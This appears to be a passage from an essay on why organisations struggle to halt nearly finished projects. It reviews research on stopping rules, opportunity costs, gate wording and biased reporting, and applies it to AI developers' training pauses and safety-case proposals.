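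The proposal also would not remove the completion effect. A training run can itself be 90 percent complete, and the people in charge may be as reluctant to stop it as to cancel a launch. But the proposal would give them more chances to stop, including some when a lot of work was still left.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that developers' policies already included tests during training and conditions for halting development. OpenAI's proposal would also require a written argument before the next stretch of training. Some outside scrutiny is moving earlier too. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its first outside assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and complains that the assessors have less access than the company's chief executive had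 promised.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to improve its alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt from the wait and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

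A completion effect should be weakest at the delay to pretraining, because the expensive training hasn't begun. The 14-day wait is harder to keep to, because the model is already trained and researchers have an immediate use for it. Amodei wants legislation to extend this wait to 60 to 90 days for every leading developer.

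## What helps people stop a project late?

The best-supported remedy is for a company to set a stopping rule in advance, such as dropping a product if its market share falls below a certain level. But such a rule can make people more willing to continue when a product only just misses the target. Researchers have mostly tested this and other remedies on failing projects in general, so we have to infer how well they would work on nearly finished ones.

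### Stopping rules fixed in advance

A company can decide what would count as failure early in a project, before the end is close enough to influence anyone. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested rules of this kind in controlled experiments in which senior executives decided whether to withdraw a new product after a failed launch. The executives were strongly biased towards keeping it, and the researchers tried five decision aids to reduce that bias.

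None of the five aids removed the bias completely. Letting executives set their own rule at launch did little, but committing them to a predetermined rule was the second most effective aid. Bringing in a new decision-maker was slightly more effective. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) found in nine years of data from 132 California banks that executive turnover predicted provisions for loan losses.

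One possible reason the two kinds of rule differ is that people who write their own can set an easy target or feel free to change it later. A predetermined rule makes both harder.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several techniques for reducing commitment to losing courses of action. One of the three most effective was setting minimum targets that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy.

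It is less clear that a rule would weaken the completion effect. The executives were deciding about a product that was already on sale, so being close to finishing its development could not have influenced them.

### When a product only just misses the target

Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, suspected that a minimum target might become a new goal. A manager with no hope of reaching a product's original sales target may still hope to reach the minimum. If sales are close to that minimum, the goal gradient could make her keener to continue.

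Liang tested this in two experiments with MBA students, who read about a new car valve that had been on the market for two years. In the first, some students learned that the valve needed a market share of at least 25 percent and had slipped to 23.75 percent. In the second, the minimum was 10 percent and the actual share was 9.5 percent. Other students saw the same results without a minimum. Some had decided to launch the valve themselves, while others had taken over from somebody else. The table shows how many wanted to continue.

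| Valve's market share | Who launched it | With a minimum | Without a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.75% (minimum 25%) | The student | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| 23.75% (minimum 25%) | Somebody else | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| 9.5% (minimum 10%) | The student | 65% | 60% |
| 9.5% (minimum 10%) | Somebody else | 56% | 25% |

The minimum made students more willing to continue in every row, although the differences among those who had launched the valve could easily be due to chance. Across both experiments, it multiplied the odds of continuing by about two and a half. In the second experiment, some students read an explicit rule that the company should end the project if its share was below 10 percent, and 60 percent of them continued anyway.

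Students with a minimum also rated the valve's performance as less bad and thought its goal was easier to reach. This could be rational. A minimum of 25 percent suggests that the company could accept 25 percent, so 23.75 percent may be better news than it would seem to a student without a minimum. But this doesn't justify ignoring a rule to stop.

The students were close to a pass mark, not the end of a project. A product that narrowly fails its last test before launch is close to both, and the two pressures might add up, but Liang's experiments don't test that.

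Liang still recommends stopping rules and suggests training people to stick to them. A company could also say in advance what happens after a near miss, so nobody has to decide whether 23.75 percent is close enough. Few companies may use stopping rules this way. Liang cites research from 2014 in which no product team reported using them to reduce escalation.

### Why better information may not be enough

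Better information did not greatly reduce the bias toward continuing in the experiments by Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, although it should help if people continue because they misjudge a project. It also helps little if the project team withholds bad news, which people seem more likely to do near completion.

Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, offer an explanation for why managers continue a project even after receiving bad news. They asked managers whether to launch a product and later whether to keep it, varying how involved the managers were in the first decision, how positive their initial beliefs were and how badly the product did. Managers kept failing products mainly because they let their early optimism influence how they read the new figures. Even managers who had not been involved in the first decision made this mistake.

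Biyalogorsky and colleagues describe how a manager revises her estimate of something like market share with a formula:

revised estimate = *a* × new figure + *b* × earlier estimate + *c* × earlier opinion of the whole product

A sensible manager weights the new figure and her earlier estimate by how reliable each one is. But *c*, the weight on how much she likes the product, should be zero, because liking the product is not evidence about its market share. Suppose she expected a share of 30 percent, the new figure is 20 percent and she trusts both equally. Her revised estimate should be 25 percent. If her high opinion of the product adds 3 points, she will estimate 28 percent instead. If the product needs 27 percent to be worth keeping, she will keep it by mistake.

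More accurate figures would not correct this error, because it comes from how she combines them with what she already believed. A company could ask reviewers to write down what the new figures imply before they look at the old forecast. This idea follows from the explanation, but the experiment did not test it. It also isn't specific to late projects, since early optimism could distort any later review.

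### Making failure less threatening

A manager who expects stopping to damage her career has a reason to continue regardless of the figures. Making bad outcomes less threatening was also among the most effective techniques in Simonson and Staw's comparison. A company might do this by assuring managers that a cancelled project won't count against them.

Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested similar advice in a working organisation because most of the research behind it had used students in controlled settings. Reducing the risk of a project's failure did not reduce escalation in that organisation. This was only one organisation, and lowering the risk of failure is not quite the same as lowering the penalty for it, but the result gives reason to doubt that the technique is as effective in workplaces as in laboratories.

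Companies can also try holding managers accountable for how they reach a decision instead of how it turns out. The evidence that this helps has weakened. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Simonson and Staw's work, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible but didn't get the original effects. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger form of accountability. Their replication was about accountability, so it isn't evidence against minimum targets.

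Reducing people's need to defend an earlier choice may also help less with stopping late projects than early ones. In Schmidt's car-sensor experiment, people who had chosen the project were more willing than others to continue at the early review, but the difference was not reliable just before launch. Conlon and Garland found a completion effect whether or not students were responsible for the original investment. If people want to finish projects they didn't choose, protecting them from blame won't change that.

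### Showing what else the money could do

People deciding whether to continue a troubled project often ignore its opportunity cost, which is what the same money could earn elsewhere. Northcraft and Neale (1986), in *Opportunity Costs and the Framing of Resource Allocation Decisions*, argue that when people ignore this cost, they see a setback as a choice between a certain loss and a gamble that might avoid it. They found that making opportunity costs more explicit changed how people saw the choice and brought their decisions closer to what a cost-benefit analysis would recommend.

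Suppose a company has spent 9 million dollars on a product and needs 1 million more to finish it. The finished product has a 5 percent chance of being worth 10 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. Finishing is a bad investment, because the company would pay 1 million for something worth half a million on average. But a manager who thinks only about this project sees a certain loss of 9 million if she stops and a small chance of breaking even if she goes on.

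Now suppose she learns that another team could reliably turn the same 1 million dollars into 1.3 million.

| Choice | Possible results | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the product | 95% chance of losing $10 million, 5% chance of breaking even | $9.5 million |
| Stop and keep the money | Certain loss of $9 million | $9 million |
| Stop and fund the other team | Certain loss of $8.7 million | $8.7 million |

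Stopping was the better choice all along, but it now offers a gain she would have to give up to gamble.

At work, people usually have to estimate the value of an alternative themselves. A manager might be shown a proposal from colleagues who want the money, but the return they forecast is rarely reliable. It may be as optimistic as the forecast that got her own project started. Naming an alternative could therefore lead a company to drop a good project when it is almost finished.

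Reminding managers of a better use for the money still seems well suited to late projects. In the fishing game, players with nearly full nets paid less attention to better offers than to bad news about their own catch. If managers do the same, the reminder would give them the information they are most likely to overlook. But Northcraft and Neale studied setbacks, not nearness to completion, so this remains a guess. The reminder would fail if people near the end value finishing more than the alternative.

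### How should a gate word its question?

An organization can require reviewers to approve a project's next payment for it to continue, or let it continue unless they order it to stop. The choice is the same, but people may decide differently. Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, found that people were more willing to continue when continuing required action.

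Their explanation is that bad news makes people want to act. They build on an experiment about two football coaches who both lose a match, one after bringing in three new players and the other after changing nothing. In that experiment, 78 percent of people thought the coach who had made changes would feel more regret, but only 31 percent thought so when both teams had also lost their previous match. After a defeat, people expect a coach to act and would blame him more for doing nothing.

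Feldman and Wong adapted the radar-blank plane story. The company had spent $5 million of its $10 million when a rival brought out a better-designed product. In one version, the project would end unless participants acted to authorise more money, and in the other, it would continue unless they acted to stop it. Participants rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

| Participants | Continuing requires action | Stopping requires action | Difference in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
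|---|---|---|---|
| 82 students in Hong Kong | 57.2 | 39.8 | 0.62 (0.18 to 1.06) |
| 166 Americans online | 53.5 | 45.0 | 0.27 (−0.03 to 0.58) |
| 198 Americans online | 49.5 | 38.9 | 0.31 (0.03 to 0.59) |
| 152 students in Hong Kong | 54.3 | 44.0 | 0.41 (0.09 to 0.73) |

The average effect was 0.37 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.53. The last row uses the answers students gave after imagining how they would feel if their decision turned out well or badly. Using their first answers, which differed by only 0.27, would lower the average to roughly 0.33.

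The first experiment may overstate the effect of the wording. In the version where continuing required action, participants decided whether to authorise one year's budget, so they could reasonably expect another chance to stop the following year. In the other version, the company had already set aside the whole budget. In the later experiments, both versions of the question covered the money for the rest of the project, and the effects were smaller, although this difference could be due to chance.

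Gates often require approval for a project to continue. A form might read, "Approve 1 million dollars to complete the product. Without approval, the project ends." In these experiments, this kind of wording made people more inclined to continue, even though it seems strict because the project ends by default. A form that reads "The project will continue unless this committee orders it to stop" should produce more votes to stop.

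But under the second form, the project continues by default if the committee postpones its meeting or can't agree. Participants in the experiments had to give an answer, so the results don't show how often real reviewers would let a project continue without deciding. For a dangerous product, that risk could easily matter more than a few points' difference in willingness to stop. This is one reason to make those who want to continue justify it, as proposals for safety cases before further AI training do.

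A neutral question may avoid most of the problem. In the last two experiments, some participants chose between proceeding and terminating. Their willingness was about 3 points higher than when stopping required action and about 8 points lower than when continuing required action, though these differences could be due to chance. Reviewers at a gate could also be asked to choose between two actions, such as releasing the money to this project or to another one. That would also tell them about an alternative, but these experiments didn't test such a question.

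The wording is unlikely to cancel out the completion effect, which was larger than 0.37 standard deviations in both of Conlon and Garland's experiments. Feldman and Wong also used only one story, about a project halfway through its budget and schedule. The wish to finish may be fairly weak at that point, so the wording could matter more than it would just before launch.

### When a remedy distorts the reports

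A company that tries to curb commitment can also change what its staff report. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied one such attempt in bank lending in *Banking on Commitment*. The attempt had both intended and unintended consequences, and affected how lenders rated risk.

It is easy to see how this could happen. If a poor risk rating brings closer supervision, or takes a borrower away from the lender who knows him, the lender has a reason not to give that rating. Suppose a bank has 100 loans that deserve a poor rating, and would normally deal with 30 of them in time. It introduces a special review that deals with half of all the loans with a poor rating. If lenders keep rating honestly, the bank will now deal with 50. But if they give 50 of the loans a better rating than they deserve, and nobody looks at those again, the bank will deal with only 25 and would have been better off without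 the review. (These numbers are invented, and the break-even point is 40 hidden loans.)

The same could happen to a company that sends every project marked "red" to a special gate. Project managers might mark more projects "amber" instead, especially those near completion. A trigger that the project's staff can't influence, such as a date or a spending limit, would be harder to avoid, but it would also send healthy projects to the gate.

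### Which remedies have evidence from late projects?

Boehne and Paese's property experiment comes closest to testing what helps people stop near completion. Many participants finished the project at a loss even though they knew the sales price and had to account for their decisions. Everyone worked under these conditions, so the experiment can't show how many more would have finished without them, but clear figures and accountability were evidently not enough to prevent it.

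| Remedy | What it is meant to counter | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the sales price and holding people accountable | Guesswork and carelessness | Developments at different levels of completion |
| A stopping rule fixed in advance | Standards that slip as a project proceeds | Failing products already on the market |
| Making failure less threatening | The need to defend an earlier choice | Losing courses of action in general |
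| Naming another use for the money | Neglect of alternatives | Projects that had met setbacks |
| Not presenting continuation as the active choice | The urge to act after bad news | A project with half its budget spent |

For every row after the first, the benefit near completion is an inference. The inference is most plausible for naming another use for the money, because people seem to lose sight of alternatives as they approach a goal. It is least plausible for making failure less threatening, because the wish to defend an earlier choice seems to matter less by then. Stopping rules fall in between, because a company can write one before anybody feels close to the end, but somebody still has to follow it when the product is almost ready and has narrowly missed the target.
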